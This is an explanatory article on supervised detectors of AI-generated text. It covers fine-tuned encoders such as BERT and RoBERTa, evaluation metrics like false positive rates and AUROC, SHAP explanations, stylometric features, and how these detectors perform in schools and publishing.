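# Supervised classifiers for AI-generated text: fine-tuned transformers, stylometric features, and how well they generalise

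## What is a supervised detector of AI-generated text, and how is it scored?

A supervised detector of AI-generated text is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, wrote a given text. "Supervised" means that the program learned from labelled examples. Its developers collected texts written by people and texts generated by a language model, labelled each one, and ran a training procedure that adjusted the program until its scores agreed with the labels. Many developers start from an encoder, a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa that turns a text into a list of numbers, and train it further on the labelled texts. Others fit a simpler classifier to measurable features of style, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of", and some systems use both methods.

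According to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026), classifiers of the first sort perform exceptionally well when the test texts closely resemble the training texts. Outside the laboratory, texts often differ from the training texts, for example because they come from a new AI model or are in a different genre or language. Most of the disagreement about these detectors is over how much their performance drops when that happens.

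### Why generated text might carry a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one, the token joins the text, and the cycle repeats. (The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step.)

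The rule for picking each token affects the quality of the text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue passages from the web under different rules. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the text fell into loops. When they drew at random from the full set of probabilities, it became incoherent, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one. Practical systems therefore trim or reshape the probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become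 about 78%, 20% and 2%.

All of these rules favour likely words, and people use unlikely words fairly often. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, ranked each word of a text by the probability GPT-2 gave it. Words outside the top 100 predictions were 2.41 times as frequent in human texts as in generated ones. Colouring the words by rank helped 35 students tell real articles from generated ones, raising their accuracy from 54% to 72%.

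This trace is avoidable, since Holtzman and colleagues could tune nucleus sampling until its output was, on average, about as predictable as human text. But today's chatbots have also gone through post-training, in which developers train a model on human preferences so that it behaves like a helpful assistant, and this may leave its own trace. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) illustrates the mechanism with synonyms. If a person barely cares which of two synonyms appears, the best policy under standard preference training still picks one nearly every time. Across thousands of such choices, that would produce a narrow and recognisable style.

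*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their post-trained versions. Both continued the same human-written openings at matched lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero, also commercial, flagged 84.5% and 2.9% respectively.

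That is a huge gap, but I would be wrong to call base-model text undetectable on the strength of it.

 

In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), DivEye, a detector that tracks how the predictability of words varies through a text, classified base-model text with 97.33% accuracy and did even better on text from post-trained models. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares four pairs of base and post-trained models and reports no significant difference in their stylistic distance from human writing. It attributes that distance to pretraining, which rewards high-probability patterns. The most likely explanation for the differing results is that generated text differs from human text in several ways, and different detectors rely on different ones.

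Text length also matters. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compressed texts with gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks regular text more than irregular text. Model-written documents shrank more than human ones, and they kept getting more compressible after about 20 sentences, while human documents levelled off. The difference faded in short, fragmented social-media posts.

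### What a detector has to decide

The basic task is to classify a whole text as written by a person or by an AI. A harder task is to identify which generator wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested leading chatbots on this harder task, using stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models made by 11 companies. The best chatbots named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of the texts from the other eight. They usually mistook Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude.

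Mixed text is the hardest to label. A person may draft an essay and ask a chatbot to polish it, or take a chatbot's outline and write every sentence alone. Desai and colleagues separate the prose of a document from its ideas and ask who supplied each. Even then, the correct label depends on a convention. Their benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, and one of them includes edits that change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold. Two detectors can therefore disagree about such a document without either being wrong, and a score on mixed text means little unless the reader knows which convention was used to label it.

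### The alternatives to a trained classifier

Supervised detectors need only the text itself, which is why *MD-ProTector* (2026) describes them as a practical choice for large-scale use. There are two older alternatives.

A zero-shot detector applies a fixed statistic and needs no labelled training texts. DetectGPT, for example, makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model assigns the original a higher probability than the altered versions. This tends to be true of generated text (*Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, 2025). Such methods work best with access to the internals of the model that wrote the text (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). Some supervised classifiers take the same statistics as inputs.

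A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's owner inserts as the model generates text, for instance by making a secret subset of words more likely. It can be very reliable when the owner cooperates, but it can't identify text from anyone else's model. Owners also have a commercial reason not to use watermarks. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) cites an internal OpenAI survey in which about 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

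Asking a chatbot is a newer alternative to using a trained detector, and it used to work badly. On the 860-document test that Desai and colleagues ran, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% at identifying who wrote the prose, when giving the same answer every time would have earned 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. On their full collection of about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by humans, while Pangram flagged none. Chatbots can also give reasons for a verdict, which most trained detectors cannot. The case for training a special classifier now depends on advantages other than accuracy on familiar benchmarks, most obviously cost.

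### How to score a detector

Most detectors return a number, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which the number counts as "AI". Every verdict then falls into one of four boxes. Take an invented detector and test it on 1,000 AI texts and 1,000 human texts:

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI texts | 980 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| 1,000 human texts | 80 false positives | 920 true negatives |

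Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, which here is 980 plus 920 out of 2,000, or 95%. Despite this high accuracy, the detector wrongly flags 8% of human texts, which is its false positive rate (FPR). Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of AI texts that it catches, is 98%. A teacher who ran this detector on essays that 100 students wrote themselves should expect it to wrongly flag eight of them.

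Suppose a second detector catches only 910 of the AI texts but flags only 10 of the human ones. Its accuracy is also 95%, but its FPR is 1%, so a school using it would wrongly flag less of its students' own writing than with the first detector.

Macro-F1, another common score, does not distinguish the two detectors either. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts labelled as that class that belong to it) and recall (the share of texts belonging to that class that are labelled as such). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the AI and human classes. The first detector has F1 scores of 0.951 and 0.948, the second has 0.948 and 0.952, and both have a macro-F1 of 0.950.

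Accuracy is also misleading when the classes are unequal. On a test set of 1,900 AI texts and 100 human ones, a program that labels everything "AI" is 95% accurate. For this reason, *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) uses balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of human texts correctly labelled human. The same program would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But it averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. For example, a detector might give 50 of 1,000 human texts the highest scores, perhaps because those writers are unusually formal, and rank the other 950 below every AI text. Its AUROC would be 0.95. But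 any threshold low enough to catch a single AI text would also flag those 50 human texts, an FPR of 5%, so at an FPR of 1% the detector would catch no AI texts. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, warn that detectors can keep a respectable AUROC with almost no recall at a low FPR.

Many evaluations therefore now lead with the TPR at a fixed FPR. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of human texts, and then measures the share of AI texts it catches. The threshold should come from separate validation texts and stay fixed for the test, as in *AEyeDE* (2026). Otherwise the score depends on a threshold that nobody could have known in advance. Some papers fix the FPR at 5% and others at 1%, and TPRs measured at different FPRs cannot be compared.

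A detector left at its default threshold can flag many human texts as AI-generated. *Who Writes What* (2025) gives false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 on RAID, a public benchmark for detectors. A RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's output flagged 15.8% of the human texts, and a detector called LLMDet flagged 96%. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, flagged none.

Very low FPRs are hard to measure because they produce few errors. At an FPR of 1%, a test with 1,000 human texts yields about ten errors. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts, but its true FPR could still be about 0.03%. Desai and colleagues decline to rank the best detectors on the basis of so few errors.

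### Who uses detectors, and what they need

Schools are the most visible users of AI-detection tools. In the 2024–25 school year, 43% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 regularly used one, up from 39% a year earlier, according to the survey in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Hand in Hand*. Another 27% had tried one (DeJager, 2026, *84% of students use AI for homework*). Half of the student work that Turnitin's software assessed showed at least some evidence of AI writing, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026).

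Several universities are dropping their detectors, mostly because of the FPR. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) describes a memo from Washington State University, which cancelled its detection contract in February. The university had run nearly 150,000 assignments through the detector in one term, and it estimated in the memo that an FPR of 1% meant almost 1,500 wrongful flags. The real number was probably lower, because the estimate treats every assignment as human-written. At 8%, the FPR of the invented detector above, the estimate would be about 12,000. A third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the detector's score was the only evidence. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) instead attributes its decision not to renew to new contract terms. A school needs an FPR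 very close to zero, plus evidence that would persuade someone other than the accuser.

Publishers have fewer texts to check and more to lose on each. In May 2026 critics accused an entrant in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and Granta, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude. Desai and colleagues describe the mockery that followed. The accusation was not established, and the story won the overall prize. A publisher can use a slow, expensive check, but it needs reasons it can show the writer.

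Platforms, by contrast, handle enormous numbers of posts, many too short to give a detector much evidence. Gehrmann and colleagues already had social-media and review-site moderators in mind in 2019. If a flag only sends a post to a human moderator, a platform can tolerate more false positives than a school can, provided that the detector is fast and copes with short texts.

Researchers use detectors to estimate how much AI writing has entered peer reviews or the news. They can tolerate errors on single texts if they know the error rates, because they can correct the total: the true share of AI texts is the flagged share minus the false positive rate (FPR), divided by the true positive rate minus the FPR. People who assemble training data for new language models use detectors to filter out machine-written pages. A false positive loses them only one page, and the price per check matters most.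 Desai and colleagues put GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram 4.1 at $376. At the lower price, checking a billion web pages would cost $27 million, so a small classifier that runs on the researcher's own machines could save a lot of money.

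## How is an encoder such as BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT trained to detect AI text?

An encoder does most of its learning before it is trained on labelled text. Google researchers built BERT as a general-purpose model, and *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a two-stage training procedure that developers of detectors still follow. In the first stage, pretraining, the model fills in blanks in books and Wikipedia articles, which need no labels. In the second, fine-tuning, a developer adds one small layer on top and trains the whole model on a particular task, which for a detector is sorting texts into human and AI.

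### From a text to a score

In *ChatGPT or Human?* (Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub, 2023), a fine-tuned DistilBERT labelled this short restaurant review as ChatGPT's work: "The waitstaff was knowledgeable and able to recommend dishes." The steps below are those of BERT. DistilBERT has the same design with fewer layers.

First, a tokeniser cuts the review into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It keeps common words whole and splits rare ones, so "waitstaff" might become "wait" and "staff". It also adds a special token at the front that doesn't represent a word. The model then turns each token into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position.

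The model then applies self-attention. For each token, it calculates weights that add up to 1 and represent how relevant each token in the text is to it. It uses these weights to mix information from the other tokens into that token's vector. The vector for "dishes" then reflects the word "recommend", which suggests food rather than washing-up. BERT's base version repeats this process through 12 layers. A generator such as GPT-2 can use only the tokens to the left of each word, because it generates text from left to right. BERT uses the tokens on both sides, which suits a detector because the text is already complete.

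The special token at the front has no meaning of its own, so its vector comes to hold information from the rest of the review. The token's vector after the last layer, h, is the model's summary of the text.

The classification layer turns that summary into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a 2 × 768 matrix of learned weights and b is a pair of learned constants, so Wh + b gives two raw scores, one for "human" and one for "AI". Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives two positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose the raw scores for the review are −1.2 for human and 2.3 for AI. Then e^2.3 is 9.97 and e^−1.2 is 0.30, so the probability of AI is 9.97 / (9.97 + 0.30), or 0.97. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the review.

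The added layer has only 1,538 parameters, while BERT has 110 million.

### Fitting the model to the labels

Before fine-tuning, this score is useless because the weights in W start out random and, as Devlin and colleagues point out, h is not yet a meaningful summary of a text. In *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), a small version of DeBERTa, a newer encoder, labelled every test text AI before fine-tuning and so got 50% right. After fine-tuning, its F1 score was 0.976.

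Training usually measures how wrong each score is with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For the review above, labelled AI, the loss is −ln(0.97), or about 0.03. If a person had written it, the correct label would have had a probability of only 0.03 and the loss would be about 3.5. The training program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and changes it slightly in that direction. It then repeats this with the next batch of texts, often 32 at a time. Confident mistakes have the most effect, because the size of each change depends on the gradient, which is how quickly the loss changes as the raw scores change. The gradient for a human text with an AI score of 0.97 is more than 30 times as large as for an AI text with the same score.

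The learning rate sets the size of each step. Devlin and colleagues tried four values between 0.00002 and 0.00005 and kept whichever worked best on held-out data. The steps are this small because large ones would destroy what the encoder learned in pretraining. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a comparison of many detectors, used 0.00002 for its encoders and a rate 50 times as high for a small network that started from random weights and so had no pretraining to preserve.

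An epoch is one pass through the training texts. Devlin and colleagues used three, while Baidya and colleagues used one, which meant roughly a thousand batches for their larger collection. With too many epochs, the model starts to memorise individual texts and does worse on new ones. The standard precaution is early stopping, in which the developer sets aside some of the labelled texts (10% in the study by Baidya and colleagues), checks the model on them regularly and stops training when the score no longer improves. Because the held-out texts usually come from the same generators and genres as the rest, early stopping can detect that a model is memorising essays but not that it is learning the habits of a single chatbot.

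### What BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT learned beforehand

During pretraining, 15% of the tokens in a passage are hidden, and BERT learns to predict them from the words on both sides. It also learns to predict whether one of two passages follows the other in the original document. The training text was about 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia.

RoBERTa, from Facebook, has almost the same architecture as BERT but received much more training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They used more than 160 gigabytes of text, adding news and web pages, and trained for longer in larger batches. They also hid a fresh selection of tokens each time the model saw a passage, and dropped the exercise with paired passages because it did not help.

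DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT that Hugging Face made by distillation, which means training a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why this works with BERT's predictions for the missing word in "the beginning of a beautiful [MASK]". BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life", and small ones to "future", "story" and "world". The student learns from the teacher's whole list of probabilities, including which wrong answers are nearly right, whereas ordinary pretraining uses only the word that was really there.

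DistilBERT is trained with three losses. One trains it to match BERT's output probabilities, another trains it to produce internal vectors that point in the same direction as BERT's, and the last is BERT's usual fill-in-the-blank loss. DistilBERT has six layers instead of 12, and they start as copies of every other layer of BERT. Starting from these copies mattered more than any single loss. Without them, DistilBERT's average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell by 3.7 points, while dropping the fill-in-the-blank loss lowered it by only 0.3.

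DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It finished a test in 410 seconds, while BERT took 668 on the same processor. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, and BERT scored 79.5.

Newer encoders change the pretraining task or the architecture. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) replaces filling in blanks with detecting substitutions. A smaller network swaps some of the words in a passage, and DeBERTa-v3 has to mark which tokens are replacements. Its self-attention also keeps a token's content and position in separate vectors. The comparisons below give little support for the idea that DeBERTa-v3 excels at detecting AI text, even though its pretraining task seems similar. ModernBERT returns to filling in blanks. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained it on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific writing, and redesigned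 it for speed and long inputs.

### OpenAI's GPT-2 detector

OpenAI, which built the language model GPT-2, also published the first widely used detector of this kind. It released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, from a version with 124 million parameters up to one with 1.5 billion, because it worried about fake news and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the detector, which OpenAI published with the largest version.

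They first tried a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. When GPT-2 sampled from its full probability distribution, this classifier was 88% accurate on text from the smallest version and 74% accurate on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning RoBERTa raised accuracy on the largest version to about 95%. RoBERTa also outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size. This was surprising because the developers of Grover, a fake news generator, had argued that a generator is the best detector of its own text.

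OpenAI then trained detectors on text from each combination of GPT-2's four sizes and three sampling methods, and tested every detector on all twelve combinations. Detectors trained on text from a large GPT-2 worked well on text from smaller ones, but those trained on text from a small GPT-2 did worse on text from larger ones.

The sampling method mattered even more. A detector trained on top-k text (k = 40) from the largest GPT-2 model was about 99% accurate on other top-k text, but only about 50% accurate, no better than chance, on text sampled from the full probability distribution. It had most likely learned to treat a lack of rare words as a sign of AI text, and full sampling includes rare words. A detector trained on nucleus-sampled text, which is harder to classify, scored between 94% and 97% on all 12 combinations.

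So the choice of training texts could matter more than the choice of encoder, even with a single family of generators. A later section covers how detectors cope with generators from other families. OpenAI's detector is still used as a baseline in *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025), which retrained it for newer generators, with early stopping.

### Texts of more than 512 tokens

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens at a time. In pretraining, BERT learned a separate vector for each of 512 positions, so it has none for later positions. Two of the 512 tokens are special tokens, which leaves 510 for the text. Solaiman and colleagues equate 100 RoBERTa tokens with about 70 English words, so the limit is around 360 words.

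The simplest solution is to truncate the text and score only the opening, which discards about three-quarters of a 1,500-word essay. This matters less if one author wrote everything, because accuracy rises quickly with length. OpenAI's detector exceeded 90% accuracy at about 70 words. But a student who wrote the introduction and had a chatbot write the rest would go undetected.

A developer can instead split the essay into windows, score each one and combine the scores. Solaiman and colleagues found that scoring several sections separately was slightly more accurate than scoring the full text at once. If the detector averages the scores, one fully AI-written window among five human ones barely changes the result. If it flags the essay whenever any window crosses the threshold, it catches that window but produces more false positives. With five windows and an FPR of 1% on each, the FPR for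 a whole human essay could be as high as 5%.

ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, or about 5,700 words. In an ordinary encoder, every token attends to every other, so a text 16 times as long needs 256 times as many comparisons. In ModernBERT, only every third layer works that way, and in the others each token attends only to a window of 128 tokens around it. ModernBERT also replaces the table of learned positions with rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating vectors. This makes it easier to extend a model to longer texts. Warner and colleagues pretrained ModernBERT on 1.7 trillion tokens in passages of up to 1,024 tokens, then raised the limit to 8,192 for another 300 billion. They report that it processes 8,192-token inputs almost twice as fast as earlier models.

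For even longer documents, a detector could run the encoder on several windows of the text and average the resulting vectors before classification, so that the classification layer makes one prediction for the whole document. *EpiLens* (2026) does this with ModernBERT to classify epidemiology papers, not to detect AI text.

### Which encoder detects best?

Three studies each ran several encoders on the same texts. The oldest, *TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020), collected 25,572 tweets, half of them human and half from 23 bots that imitated 17 real Twitter accounts. The bots' generators ranged from simple word-chain programs to GPT-2. Baidya and colleagues used answers to questions by people and by ChatGPT, matched by length so that a detector could not tell them apart by word count. *Mixture of Detectors* (Lekkala, Annepaka and colleagues, 2025) used 80,000 texts in five genres,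 with AI texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Parameters | Tweets (Fagni and colleagues) | Answers (Baidya and colleagues) | Five genres (Lekkala and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 88.7% | 95.0% | 99.25% |
| BERT | 110 million | 89.1% | 90.4% | 98.03% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 89.6% | 96.8% | 97.05% |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | – | – | 99.45% |
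| DeBERTa-v3 | 184 million | – | 88.9% | 98.37% |
| Best small network trained from scratch | – | 85.1% | 99.2% | 98.42% |

These accuracies are for familiar kinds of text, and the ranking of the encoders changes between studies. RoBERTa is the most accurate encoder on tweets and answers but the least accurate on the five genres. DistilBERT beats BERT, the model it was distilled from, in two of the three studies, so its smaller size does little to reduce accuracy here.

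Much of the spread in accuracy comes from the threshold. On the answers, all five encoders that Baidya and colleagues tested (the fifth was ELECTRA) had an AUROC above 0.99, yet their accuracies ranged from 86% to 97%. The encoders gave AI texts an average score of at least 0.999, so nearly all their mistakes were human texts that scored above 0.5. The published accuracies imply that BERT flagged about 19% of the human answers and RoBERTa about 6%. A higher threshold, chosen on validation texts, would probably have removed most of that difference.

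Lekkala and colleagues also report that RoBERTa flagged 5.8% of the human texts as AI and ModernBERT 0.13%, although their accuracies are only 2.4 points apart. The tradeoff was that ModernBERT missed 1% of the AI texts.

DeBERTa-v3's poor result on the answers may be due more to how it was trained than to the model itself. The model is prone to numerical problems, and Baidya and colleagues had to train it at full precision with a smaller batch and use the final checkpoint instead of the best one. One epoch may also have been too few.

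On the answers in the last row of the table, a network with under 5 million parameters, which looks only at short runs of words, beat all the encoders. It got 99% right, so the test is too easy to tell good detectors apart. Encoders had a larger advantage on harder tasks. On tweets, which are short, Fagni and colleagues got 77% to 81% with classifiers that used word frequencies. Classifiers trained on BERT's vectors, without fine-tuning the encoder, got 83% to 84%. Fine-tuning BERT itself raised this to 89%, so pretraining and fine-tuning each contributed. When Lekkala and colleagues also had classifiers name the generator, ModernBERT's lead over the best word-frequency classifier grew from 1.1 points to 3.0.

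GPT-2's tweets were the hardest for every method in *TweepFake* to detect, and a small network that reads one character at a time caught more of them than any other detector.

### Which words move the score?

A fine-tuned encoder outputs a score but no explanation for it. The most common way to explain the score is SHAP, which divides it among the words of the text using a rule from game theory for splitting a payout fairly among players. SHAP hides some of the words, records how the score changes, and averages each word's effect over many combinations of the others.

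Suppose a detector scores the restaurant review at 0.50 with both "waitstaff" and "knowledgeable" hidden, 0.80 with only "waitstaff" visible, 0.70 with only "knowledgeable" visible, and 0.95 with both visible. "Waitstaff" adds 0.30 when it is revealed first and 0.25 when it is revealed second, so its share is the average, 0.275. Likewise, the share for "knowledgeable" is 0.175. The two shares add up to 0.45, the total rise from 0.50 to 0.95.

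Mitrović and colleagues used SHAP to see which words influenced their DistilBERT detector, which was 98% accurate at telling human restaurant reviews from ChatGPT's. "Waitstaff", "knowledgeable" and "incredibly polite" pushed scores towards ChatGPT, while "we", "me", expressions of feeling and rude words such as "sucks" pushed them towards human. Accuracy dropped to 79% when ChatGPT rephrased human reviews instead of writing its own. In one rephrased review that the detector missed, "milkshake" and "chocolate" counted as evidence of a human, which makes sense because those details came from a human reviewer.

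*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) found a similar weakness when it used SHAP to analyse RoBERTa and DistilBERT detectors of AI-written local news. Concrete details pushed the scores towards human. DistilBERT gave a made-up report of a trial involving "Cowboys For Trump" an AI score of 0.02%, and RoBERTa's score was almost as low. Chatbots can invent such details on request, so a detector that treats them as signs of human writing can miss AI text.

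Other explanations are harder to interpret. *CHEAT* (2023) studied a detector of ChatGPT-written scientific abstracts and found that its most influential tokens included fragments such as "tunv" and "gran". Its influential phrases included "it holds great potential", which is plausibly a habit of ChatGPT's, and "mapping of mobile robots", which is a topic.

There is some evidence that SHAP describes detectors correctly. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) compared it with LIME and Anchor on three detectors. SHAP's explanations were the most faithful to the detectors, the most stable, and the most helpful to people predicting what a detector would do. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined a detector's internal vectors instead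 of its input words. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses these vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set, on a fine-tuned detector. They then generated a plain-language description of each feature, discarded the features whose descriptions were inaccurate, and trained a small classifier on the rest. Many of the remaining features matched specific habits of AI writing, so a reader can check a verdict against those habits and not just against highlighted words.

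Even a perfect explanation of a detector only shows how that detector works. Mitrović and colleagues warn that their explanations depend on the data. Their 395 ChatGPT reviews all came from prompts the researchers wrote, one of which told ChatGPT not to name the restaurant, so the prompts may be partly responsible if the reviews lack specifics. SHAP can't show whether a pattern is typical of ChatGPT or only of one collection of texts, because the detector never had to distinguish the two. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) notes that few studies have used explanations to test whether detectors pick up authorship or only the style of a corpus.

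An explanation also cannot show that a verdict is right. SHAP divides up the score of a wrongly flagged human review the same way it divides up the score of a ChatGPT review. If a person wrote "the waitstaff was knowledgeable", SHAP would highlight the same words, and they would look like equally strong evidence of AI use.

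## Which measurable features of style separate AI text from human text?

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is an older method than fine-tuning, and scholars used it in arguments about authorship long before there were language models. A researcher decides what to measure, such as sentence length or the share of pronouns, and a program reduces each text to a short list of numbers. In fine-tuning, the training procedure finds the patterns that separate AI text from human text, and nobody can read them off an encoder's millions of parameters.

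In 1887 the physicist T. C. Mendenhall suggested in *Science* that each author has a characteristic curve, using short and long words in steady proportions. In 1963 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted common words in the *Federalist* papers, some of which either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison might have written. Hamilton often wrote "upon" and Madison hardly ever did, and the counts suggested that Madison wrote the disputed papers. Small words like this are good evidence of authorship because writers need them for every subject and choose them without much thought.

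John Burrows introduced Delta, a general measure of the difference in style between two sets of texts, in 2002. It compares how often each set uses the most common words, rescales the frequencies so that words like "the" don't dominate, and averages the differences. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, describe a test of Delta on texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a distance of 0.92 from the whole ChatGPT collection and 1.49 from the Gemini one. A tenth of the Gemini texts had a distance of 0.84 from the Gemini collection and 1.45 from the ChatGPT one. The smaller distances are slightly understated because each sample was part of the collection it matched, but the gap is wide.

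### Two passages, measured

The two passages below, each 40 words long, illustrate the main families of features. The brochure is a parody of a chatbot:

> The market offers a vibrant atmosphere, bringing together local farmers and artisans. Visitors can explore a selection of fresh produce, enjoying the warmth of the community. The experience highlights the importance of small businesses, fostering connection between people and place.

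The diary entry is the sort of thing a person might type on a phone:

> I went for the bread. It was gone by nine, so I bought a bag of plums off the man with the dog and ate them in the car. Half were bad! I'll go back, because the dog remembered me.

| Feature | Brochure | Diary |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 32 | 34 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Yule's K | 187.5 | 150 |
| Entropy of word frequencies (bits) | 4.81 | 4.93 |
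| Mean sentence length (words) | 13.3 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Personal pronouns | 0 | 6 |
| Adjective followed by noun | 4 | 0 |
| Letter sequence "ing" | 4 | 0 |
| Contractions | 0 | 1 |
| Gunning Fog readability score | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| Present participial clauses | 3 | 0 |

The type-token ratio measures vocabulary richness. It is the number of different words (V) divided by the total number of words (N), with "token" here meaning a whole word. The brochure's ratio is 12/12, or 1.00, after one sentence, 22/26, or 0.85, after two, and 32/40, or 0.80, after three. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because every word adds one to N, but repeated words such as "the" and "of" add to V only once. A long essay will therefore score lower than a short answer by the same writer, so a fair comparison has to use the same number of words from each text.

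Yule's K, which the statistician Udny Yule devised in the 1940s, mostly avoids this problem:

K = 10,000 × (Σf² − N) / N²

Here f is the number of times each different word occurs. In the brochure "the" occurs five times, "of" three times, "a" and "and" twice each, and 28 other words once, so Σf² is 25 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 28 = 70 and K is 10,000 × 30/1,600 = 187.5. Apart from the factor of 10,000, K is roughly the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same, so a higher K means more repetition. That chance hardly changes with the length of the text if the writer's habits stay the same. Entropy, −Σ(f/N) log₂(f/N), measures how evenly a text's word count is divided among its different words, and like the type-token ratio it depends on length. All three measures are noisy on passages this short.

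Variation in sentence length separates the passages much more clearly. The brochure's sentences have 12, 14 and 14 words, and the diary's have 5, 24, 3 and 8.

Function words are the articles, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs that give sentences their grammatical structure. They make up about a third of the brochure and more than half of the diary entry. An n-gram is a sequence of n items. To count part-of-speech n-grams, a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then counts sequences such as adjective plus noun ("vibrant atmosphere"). Character n-grams are sequences of letters. They capture word endings without grammatical software, but they also capture the topic, since a text about farmers uses "farm" often.

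Punctuation is a little harder to count than it looks. Rudnicka and Juzek found that the chatbots in their collection used eight different characters as apostrophes, so a simple search for contractions missed some.

Readability formulas estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The Gunning Fog score is 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables), ignoring syllables added by endings such as "-ing". The brochure averages 13.3 words per sentence, and nine of its 40 words have three or more syllables, so its score is 0.4 × (13.3 + 22.5) = 14.3. These scores also vary with a writer's age and fluency, so they are a risky basis for accusing someone of using AI.

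The last family, grammatical constructions, requires the most software to measure. The linguist Douglas Biber compiled a widely used list of these constructions, originally to compare genres. It includes the present participial clause, such as "fostering connection between people and place", and every sentence of the brochure ends with one.

### From measurements to a verdict

The simplest common classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

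p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

The x values are the features, usually rescaled so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The β values are the weights, except for β₀, which is a constant. Suppose training gives participial clauses a weight of 1.5 and variation in sentence length a weight of −0.5, and β₀ is 0. A text that scores 2 on participial clauses and −1 on variation has a total of 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so p is 0.97. The classification layer on top of BERT does essentially the same sum, but its inputs are 768 unnamed numbers.

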